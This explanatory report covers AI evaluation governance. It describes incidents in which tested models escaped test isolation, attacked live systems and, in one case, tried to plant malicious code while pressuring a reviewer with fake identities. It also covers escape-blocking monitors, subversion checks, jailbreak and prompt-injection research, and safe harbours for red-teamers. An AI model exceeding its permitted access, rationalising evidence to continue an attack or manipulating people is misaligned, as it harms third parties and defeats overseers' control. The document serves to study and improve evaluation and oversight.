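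Anthropic said that both companies could have checked the connections before testing and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, citing a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a review looks for causes without punishing individuals. This approach makes cooperation easier, since a partner that expects punishment has a reason to hide things, but it does not settle who should compensate a victim.

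Irregular accepted that it had overlooked the real web address, but said the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The same mistake with internet access could have caused all three, but a company that was broken into would still regard that as a separate incident.

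The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular gave no total count of incidents. It quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who criticised the post for not giving dates, naming who was responsible for the repairs or providing criteria that outsiders could use to check them. The article also says the post did not mention whether the affected third parties had been notified, but Irregular's published text says it ensured they were. The other criticisms are fair. A developer deciding whether to hire Irregular again would need to know how many test environments had an open connection and for how long.

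These disputes concern the test environment, but the models' conduct also matters. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It relied partly on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on that reasoning. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued their task recklessly.

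The evidence came partly from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. Researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, but its behaviour did not meaningfully change until the signs were unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own according to July's account, kept attacking in most of its reruns. This is also a reason for caution about Google's claim, since a model that stopped in three cases might not stop in a fourth.

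If the open connection had been the only cause, whoever was supposed to close it would bear most of the responsibility. But when a model attacks a system despite signs that the system is real, its developer also bears some responsibility. Anthropic now accepts both causes. It believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but says Claude should behave well even when isolation fails.

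### The UK AI Security Institute's own tests

AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to see what the models could do with the resources available to a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

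In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI accepts in its report that the evaluation's design contributed to the incident. Errors in some prompts implied that the exercise could not be solved within the permitted limits. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The prompt errors do not explain all of the misbehaviour,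 because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI published far more detail than Irregular, including the number of runs and the models involved. But OpenAI says it learned of the incident only on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped the tests. AISI spent part of that time reviewing the runs. An early warning without the details would still have been useful to OpenAI, because other testers might have been running its models under similar conditions.

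### Why Anthropic halted outside tests and resumed them

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs that Claude had reached the internet and before it knew how many breaches there had been. It soon resumed internal tests, but external tests of unreleased models remained on hold for several weeks. On 31 August it announced that these external tests had restarted. Anthropic said it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of protection and needed several layers.

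During the pause it built a monitor that blocks a model's action when it detects an attempt to escape. It also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Under these practices, tests normally run without internet access, which the tester confirms before every evaluation. The tester also has the model, under close supervision, look for gaps in the environment, and checks that the exercise has a solution. The tester states the limits in every prompt and monitors each run live.

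Checking that an exercise has a solution is a sensible response to what happened at AISI, since a model that cannot finish by permitted means may look for others. Irregular and AISI both argue, however, that removing internet access can make tests less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model could do. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

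These practices put much of the new work on the tester, although Anthropic says it follows them in its own evaluations too. A small nonprofit may not have enough staff to watch thousands of runs as they happen. Anthropic could help by lending testers its monitor, checking their networks itself, and delivering models early enough for the extra checks. Sinha and colleagues' list gives duties to both sides, and a tester could ask Anthropic to make these commitments in the same document that contains the tester's own.

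## Letting employees talk to outside evaluators

Employees can alert an outside evaluator to problems it would not have thought to look for in a company's documents. For example, a report on a monitoring system might give an accurate detection rate but omit that one team had stopped using the system. An engineer on that team could quickly explain this to the evaluator. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

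The investigators of the Hugging Face incident depended on help from OpenAI employees to understand the company's data. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after METR published its findings, and he says the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

### Why security teams want control

A security team can review a document before sharing it, but it can't review a conversation in advance. An engineer explaining why a safety test failed may describe the model's architecture without realising that the evaluator isn't allowed to know about it, and logins and locked-down laptops don't prevent this.

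Criminals could also pose as evaluators. The hackers who targeted METR in spring 2026 tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords, and the same trick might work on a developer's staff if they were used to answering strangers' questions. Booking all interviews through one office would make an impostor easier to spot.

Employees can also be wrong. An engineer may know only one team's side of a disagreement or repeat a rumour, and readers may take a quotation from "an OpenAI engineer" as an admission by the company. The company therefore has a fair claim to correct mistakes before publication.

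Some controls also protect employees. An employee with written permission to discuss a subject with a named evaluator can point to that permission if a manager later objects.

### From written answers to open contact

The table lists the main options, starting with the most restrictive.

| Rule | What the evaluator gains | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | Careful answers that several people may have checked | Problems it did not ask about, or that a reviewer cut |
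| Interviews with a company minder in the room | Explanations and follow-up questions | Criticism of managers and colleagues |
| A list of approved staff | Direct contact with people who know the subject | The views of anyone the company left out |
| Private interviews with staff the evaluator chooses | Franker accounts, including doubts | Concerns of people it did not think to invite |
| Open contact, in person and on internal chat | Unprompted warnings and everyday discussion | Conversations that staff move elsewhere to avoid the outsider |

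Anthropic is quite open with METR and encourages its staff to share information with METR's team. This probably helps, since employees tend to avoid conversations they aren't sure are allowed. But an employee would also want to know whether managers can find out what they said, and what would happen if they revealed too much by mistake.

OpenAI selects the employees on its approved list for talking to Apollo Research, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff, and that formal conversations must go on record. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee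 who wanted to tell Apollo about something that managers had ignored would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. In December, during a public dispute over the scope of Apollo's work, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said assessors already had contact with staff, among other things. Infobae notes that neither side publicly identified a specific access request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the list has kept Apollo from anyone it wanted to interview.

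Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's other assessors may talk to its employees. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, says assessors can talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs. Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. The terms Transluce published cover models, internal tests, transcripts and safety documents, but do not mention interviews. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says Transluce has access to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests for more access OpenAI declined, which should clarify what access it has.

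The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. Suppose four people in a team of 40 know that a safety test gave a misleading result. An evaluator who interviewed ten team members at random would have about a 70% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the company chose the ten, it could leave out all four, perhaps unintentionally, because managers tend to put forward senior people who speak well about the project. The company could instead list forbidden subjects and let the evaluator draw names from the team. Managers would still know whom the evaluator had met, so some employees might remain guarded.

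OpenAI's assessors still have no access to internal Slack. Reading it would show an evaluator what staff thought before they knew an outsider would ask, and would help the evaluator decide whom to interview. The security team has a strong objection, since one channel may mix a safety discussion with customers' names and unrelated secrets. Staff may also move awkward discussions elsewhere once they know outsiders are reading, which would make the company's own records less complete.

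### Publishing what an employee said

OpenAI also restricts how Apollo can use what employees tell it. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish information based on employee discussions only if OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to provide an attestation, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

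One claim Apollo is assessing is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they have not tried to undermine the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them. As an invented example of how the rule might work, suppose OpenAI uses a monitor to scan its agents' reasoning for such attempts. An engineer tells Apollo that the monitor was off for nine days out of 180 because it was slowing down other work. It would have missed any attempt during those nine days.

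| What happens next | What Apollo could publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the engineer's account | The monitor was off for nine days because it slowed other work |
| OpenAI declines, but the monitor's logs show the gap | The monitor recorded nothing for nine days; Apollo leaves out the reason unless it finds separate evidence |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo cannot get the logs | OpenAI declined an attestation, and Apollo cannot rule out attempts that the monitor missed |
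| OpenAI confirms only that the monitor ran for 95% of the period | The 95% figure, and the fact that OpenAI declined to confirm the rest |

Even then, OpenAI could request redactions of confidential information. The value of the third result depends on how precisely Apollo can describe its request. Readers would learn most of what they need to know if Apollo could report that OpenAI "declined to confirm that the monitor ran every day." They would learn very little if Apollo could say only that OpenAI "declined one attestation," because the company might have been protecting a trade secret. The 95% figure in the last row would be accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it that someone had switched the monitor off for nine days in a row.

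Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only three people knew about the gap, OpenAI could guess who had talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for the gap in the logs first, or by routinely asking OpenAI to confirm the monitor's running hours for every month.

The rule is reasonable for technical facts, which usually leave some trace that an evaluator can check. An attestation can be better evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company has put its name to it and can be held accountable if it is false. The rule works much less well for managers' conduct. If a manager told staff in a meeting to skip a test, there may be no record of the instruction, and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers' only protection would then be Apollo's right to report the refusal.

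### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord. All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day. Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but they disagree about whether the accusation is true and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

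Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says he believes the real cause was something else. He had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

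Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He too thinks the stated reason was a pretext, and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

Wang said she accidentally opened an email meant for executives, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Karl Koch and two others, who all describe themselves as helping AI whistleblowers.

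OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it dismissed had violated clear policies on sensitive information and committed "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and does not dismiss anyone for that. It added that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

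Both accounts could be partly true. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. So he did share some materials, in connection with his work on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The disagreement may be about whether he removed enough, or whether he had permission. An independent person could settle that by comparing the materials with the policy. It would be harder to establish whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had made the same mistake but had not criticised the company, because that would require comparing the case with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other employees.

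OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and can protect the people concerned. But Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly with any specific concerns, which it could have done without publishing anything.

Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This would be a serious contradiction if the employees shared only what OpenAI had agreed to share, but that is one of the disputed points.

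The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR shows that it had not ended the relationship, but does not explain why it dismissed the three.

That month California also sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit is broader than the dispute over the dismissals, and a ruling on it might not settle that dispute.

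### Whether other employees became afraid to talk

The three researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI replied that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

These statements are weak evidence in either direction. The researchers know the people involved but are in dispute with the company, and OpenAI's managers may not hear about it if staff are afraid of them. Frightened employees are also unlikely to give interviews. Still, an employee can become cautious without knowing who is right, just from seeing a colleague lose his job and say that the stated reason was his contact with an evaluator.

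Earlier events may have added to that caution. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what information they were supposed to have leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relays a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give relevant information to those investigating the events around Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023.

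Evaluators working inside OpenAI could collect better evidence. They could count how many invited employees agree to an interview and how many ask that no record be kept. They could also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they would tell an evaluator about a serious problem, and whether the dismissals had changed their answer. Repeating the survey at other companies would help show whether OpenAI's staff are unusually cautious.

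### Whistleblower protection

Many whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report to particular recipients, and private evaluators are rarely among them. California's general statute protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of the gravest safety incidents when they report a violation of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but neither law lists private evaluators such as METR or Apollo.

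Protection under American federal law also depends on who receives the information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to private evaluators. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report securities violations, did not protect an employee from retaliation when he had complained only inside his company.

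An engineer in California could therefore have legal protection when reporting a danger to a manager but not when repeating it to METR. Reporting it to CAISI might be protected because CAISI is a federal body, even if its staff were running the same tests as METR.

The same distinction would probably matter if any of the three researchers went to court. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify for protection if they met the legal test and he could show that they led to his dismissal. His conversations with METR would probably not qualify on their own, even if they were part of his job. The lack of a written explanation would not decide the case, because California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

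If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting concerns to someone outside the company, British law treats a report made under it as if the employee had made it to the employer. A developer could name a private evaluator such as METR or Apollo in such a procedure for its British staff.

In California, a developer could promise in its employment contracts not to punish employees for good-faith conversations with named evaluators on agreed subjects. The promise could exclude disclosure of passwords, model weights and customer data. The contract could also require the company to give written reasons, and to have someone outside the employee's chain of management review the decision, before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator. An evaluator could ask for these terms before signing its own agreement.

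## Protecting researchers who test without an invitation

Contracted evaluators can point to an agreement when a company objects to what they did. Uninvited researchers have only the terms of service that every customer accepts, which often forbid the tests they want to run.

A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models, and the terms of service make that list legally binding. To test whether a chatbot will write abuse about a religious minority, a researcher has to ask it for such abuse, probably in hundreds of ways, and every request breaks the usage policy. The developer's automated filter works only from the requests, which look the same whether she wants to publish a study or harass someone. If the developer then closes her account, she can't finish the study or check whether a later version behaves better. The PhD student whose lab OpenAI banned from its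 API was in this position.

Other researchers use an AI model to examine a different product, such as the software in a television. They need help with techniques that criminals also use, so they run into filters too. But they can switch to another AI model, whereas someone studying ChatGPT needs access to ChatGPT.

### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) calls on AI developers to protect good-faith research from both lawsuits and account bans. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot check whether each suspension was justified.

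The paper does describe one case, that of the artist Reid Southen, who is one of its authors. After he showed that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted work, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

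The paper's other evidence comes from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting their own work. Some chose milder attacks than the ones they thought most important, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Those with friends at OpenAI seemed to get into its access programme more easily. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaves out people whom the risk had deterred from doing this research at all, so it may understate the problem. The sample also consists of people with a grievance, which could lead it to overstate the problem.

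Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue anyone who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-crime law and waive any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research had been in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already offered some legal protection, but reserved "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to prove their good faith in court instead.

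Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and it would reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its business. The technical promise is weaker than the legal one, since a developer could make reasonable efforts and still ban a researcher by mistake.

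In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covered, avoid disrupting them and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law. A researcher who came across someone else's private data would have to stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though exactly what these terms covered remained unclear. Most developers did less. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by six of the paper's authors, concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, even though several had promised the White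 House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

### What developers protect

Developers have long been more willing to protect people who find security bugs than people who find harmful outputs. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI exploited a weakness in OpenAI's public forum, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and took over OpenAI employees' accounts. They used one account to propose a change in the company's private code repository. According to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, they say they stopped without examining the source code. OpenAI fixed its login system about 14 hours after receiving their report and paid them $6,500.

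A researcher who persuades ChatGPT to write something forbidden has no similar assurance. OpenAI's policy on cataloguing security vulnerabilities excludes jailbreaks and other undesirable model behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it covers, for example, ways of making a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning. This bounty also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, which researchers have to apply to join.

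The table shows how far protection extends at five developers. Most of the terms from early 2024 come from Longpre and colleagues and from a summary several of them wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Companies may have changed these terms since. The account rules for Google and Anthropic come partly from Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese news report of October 2026.

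| Developer | Security bugs | Harmful outputs | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty and a policy welcoming good-faith research; testers who make threats lose the safe harbour (2024 rules) | Bounty for some safety problems, with jailbreaks mostly excluded (2026); legal safe harbour for "academic model safety research" (2024) | Can close accounts for "cyber abuse"; users can appeal (2026) |
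| Anthropic | Safe harbour, with good faith at the company's sole discretion (2024) | Usage rules forbade "adversarial testing" (2024) | Passes flagged cyber requests to an older model; can close accounts after repeated violations; appeal form (2026) |
| Google | Bounty (2024) | Terms forbade many tests of this kind (2024) | Can restrict Gemini, and sometimes the whole Google account, after repeated violations; users can appeal (2026) |
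| Meta | Safe harbour, with good faith at the company's sole discretion (2024) | Outside the safe harbour (2024) | No published appeal process (2024) |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial attacks on its API if researchers disclosed flaws properly (2024) | Allowed on the same condition, without an explicit legal promise (2024) | No published appeal process (2024) |

A bounty's scope determines which reports the company will pay for. A researcher whose finding falls outside it may still have legal protection under another policy, but would have to work out before testing which policy applies. The protection in the last column is the weakest, because an appeal helps only after the ban has interrupted the work.

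AI developers could borrow better wording from ordinary software companies. The code-hosting site GitHub promises not to pursue researchers in its bounty programme for accidental or good-faith breaches of the programme's rules. It also gives them a limited exemption from site policies that conflict with their research. IBM (2025) has a safe harbour too, but defines the protected work as testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", so someone who tests a model for racial bias might not qualify.

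HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and give researchers legal protection. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on earlier protections for security researchers. A common text would spare researchers from interpreting each company's rules, but it protects them only from the organisations that adopt it.

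### American computer-crime and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal computer-crime statute, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. A developer could argue that a researcher who jailbreaks its model has gone beyond what the account permitted.

The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2021. In *Van Buren v. United States*, it held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database for his work and his improper purpose did not make that access a crime. A researcher with a valid account can therefore argue that asking a forbidden question breaks the developer's rules but not the Act.

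The argument is weaker once the developer has closed the researcher's account. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A developer could compare a researcher who opens a second account after a ban to Power Ventures. The researcher could reply that *Van Buren* has since narrowed the Act, and that using a chatbot open to anyone who signs up is different from collecting other people's Facebook data.

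In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that its prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers testing designed to avoid harm, where the researcher uses the results mainly to promote security or safety. It does not protect researchers from private lawsuits or state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. It is also debatable whether a test for political bias counts as promoting security or safety.

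Copyright law comes in through section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. AI researchers petitioned for an exemption from it in 2023. The Librarian of Congress refused in 2024, partly because the Copyright Office thought that researchers did not need one for their usual methods. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that section 1201 does not by itself cover any of the following:

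- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection to get past a model's safeguards;
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension;
- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

A researcher threatened under section 1201 for using one of these methods can now cite the Office's view, though a court could disagree with it. The Office also did not consider every method. According to the Center, breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably remains illegal.

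Even under the Office's position, the developer can treat a second account as a breach of contract and close it as well. OpenAI's safety bounty lists evading a ban among the abuses that outsiders should report. A researcher who wants to appeal would also be unwise to open a new account first, since the developer may count it as a further violation.

Some tests are illegal whatever the developer promises, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In many places, for example, a researcher may commit a crime by deliberately making an image generator produce sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments issue guidance on such tests and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

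### The review of ten state bills

American states have begun to regulate advanced AI without giving researchers this protection. In August 2026 Disclose.io, an advocacy group for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states. Its report, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), found that none contained a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced AI model. Four of the ten had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York.

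None of the bills forbids the research either. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including cyber attacks. The group worries that this duty gives developers another reason to refuse requests that might come from an attacker, and that they usually have no legal reason to check whether the user has permission for the work. It presents this as an inference and notes that developers refused such requests before any of the bills existed.

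The definitions differ in ways that matter to a security tester. A Michigan bill covers any cyber attack "conducted by or assisted by" a model and doesn't mention whether the person had permission. California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This leaves out most work directed by a person, but might include an authorised test in which an automated scanner runs without anyone supervising each step. Connecticut defines a cyber attack as access that is unauthorised or goes beyond what was authorised, so an authorised test doesn't count.

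The bills apply only to disasters, such as attacks that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary security research causes far less harm. But a developer can't tell from a single request how much damage it might lead to, so it may restrict the hacking skill itself. Connecticut's definition is the best of the ten for researchers, but it does not stop a developer from banning someone whose test was authorised.

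### The ban reported by log4j

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who posts on X as log4j. About two days earlier, log4j had begun describing how they took full control of their own Samsung television and found software for recording sound and tracking what they watched. When the Vietnamese news site CafeF covered the case in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"*, nobody had independently verified the findings and Samsung had not commented.

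OpenAI's email gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason and included an appeal button. log4j said the ban cost about $500. They denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and said they had only done reverse engineering on their own machine, which means taking finished software apart to learn how it works.

The most detailed report in English is Koebler's *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (2026), for the technology news site 404 Media. He links to log4j's original post and to similar complaints from other users. He sees the restrictions as big technology companies protecting other big companies from customers who want control of the devices they own.

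The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a filter that reacts too readily to anything resembling hacking. Other users reported similar problems with no apparent link to a television manufacturer. One reported a ban on 12 October, before log4j's posts about Samsung, after trying a popular reverse-engineering tool with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A developer later reported a warning for reviewing the security of their own code. Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses household devices, said that every block he had seen on reverse engineering fell into the "cyber" category, according to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*.

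On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote on X that such blocks were "mostly accidental", that Codex users were free to reverse engineer and that a fix was under way. This supports log4j's account, but Gogineni was answering complaints in general, not announcing the result of an investigation. OpenAI has not confirmed which activity led to the ban or how many other accounts it closed by mistake. Its records of log4j's requests could probably show whether the work went beyond reverse engineering, but outsiders have only log4j's description.

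OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by sending log4j the requests that led to the ban. An account owner who sees only "Cyber Abuse" can't write a useful appeal. OpenAI could identify the session without explaining how the filter works, which would address the usual objection that detailed explanations teach criminals how to get past it.

Anthropic's response to similar requests is milder. When its filters flag a request to its newer Fable models or Claude Opus 5.5 as related to cyber attacks, its programming tool Claude Code passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, reports that the older model still does the work and that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the switch does not count against the account. Users have also complained of false alarms from these filters, including one who was analysing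 a network driver for his own 3D printer. But a false alarm does much less damage if the researcher loses only the use of a better model and keeps the account.

Brown is buying hardware to run openly available models himself, which no developer can stop him from using. He used one to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank, and criminals can use the same models. If other researchers follow him, OpenAI will lose customers and be less likely to hear what the researchers find.

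### Vetted access

As an alternative, security specialists can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to verify their identity and then face fewer restrictions. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, introduced in February 2026, verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse engineer a program. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, also for vetted defenders, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for verified defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

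CafeF reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as chaining several vulnerabilities together, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. A researcher with only the ordinary model may be unable to do this work.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts companies and individuals, including independent researchers and people who maintain free software. According to Cornelißen, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees that it will approve an application. It is not publicly known whether log4j had applied to one of OpenAI's programmes.

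These schemes best suit security professionals who can give their name and employer and who need access regularly. Someone who works under a pseudonym may not want to identify themselves to a developer, particularly one they plan to criticise. A hobbyist may not realise that taking apart a television counts as cyber security until they are banned. A cyber security programme also does little for a researcher who wants to test a chatbot for racism or dangerous medical advice.

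The developer also chooses whom to admit, so it could favour people it expects to be friendly. Longpre and colleagues found the same weakness in the access programmes of 2024, where some applicants never heard back. A developer could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing its criteria, answering every application by a fixed date and giving reasons for refusals. It could report how many applicants it rejected and let someone outside the company review a sample of these cases.

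### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers object that criminals can claim to be researchers, and their own investigations support the point. OpenAI found that a hacking group called SweetSpecter had asked its models how to search for versions of Log4j, a common piece of software, that had a well-known vulnerability. A defender checking a company's servers might ask the same thing. OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes accounts apparently linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that researched vulnerabilities, debugged code and asked for advice on scripts. Without other information about the user, such requests would be hard to tell apart from legitimate work.

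Closing accounts can also disrupt real attacks. OpenAI's automated detection found a group developing malware that the company named ScopeCreep, and OpenAI banned the accounts and helped get it taken down. But the attackers had planned for bans by signing up with temporary email addresses and using each account for a single conversation, according to The Record's *OpenAI takes down ChatGPT accounts linked to state-backed hacking, disinformation*. A researcher who has used one account for four years loses far more from a ban than these attackers did.

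The objection only slightly weakens the case for the legal safe harbour, because that promise depends on what people do. A criminal who steals data or keeps a flaw secret would not meet its conditions. The developer could still sue, and the police could still prosecute. The technical safe harbour is harder to defend, because the developer has to decide whether to keep an account open before it knows how the user will behave.

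Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted universities, nonprofits or government bodies decide which researchers to admit. Each institution would be responsible for the researchers it approved and would get its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data.

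A university knows its own staff better than a developer does, and has less reason to reject research that might embarrass the company. But a university that must answer for misuse may approve only safe projects by established academics. log4j might have no university to ask. The developer could also choose institutions that rarely criticise it, so Longpre and colleagues wanted the National AI Research Resource, an American public research programme, to help select them. The scheme would still need bodies that verify independent researchers, or it would mostly help people who already have some standing.

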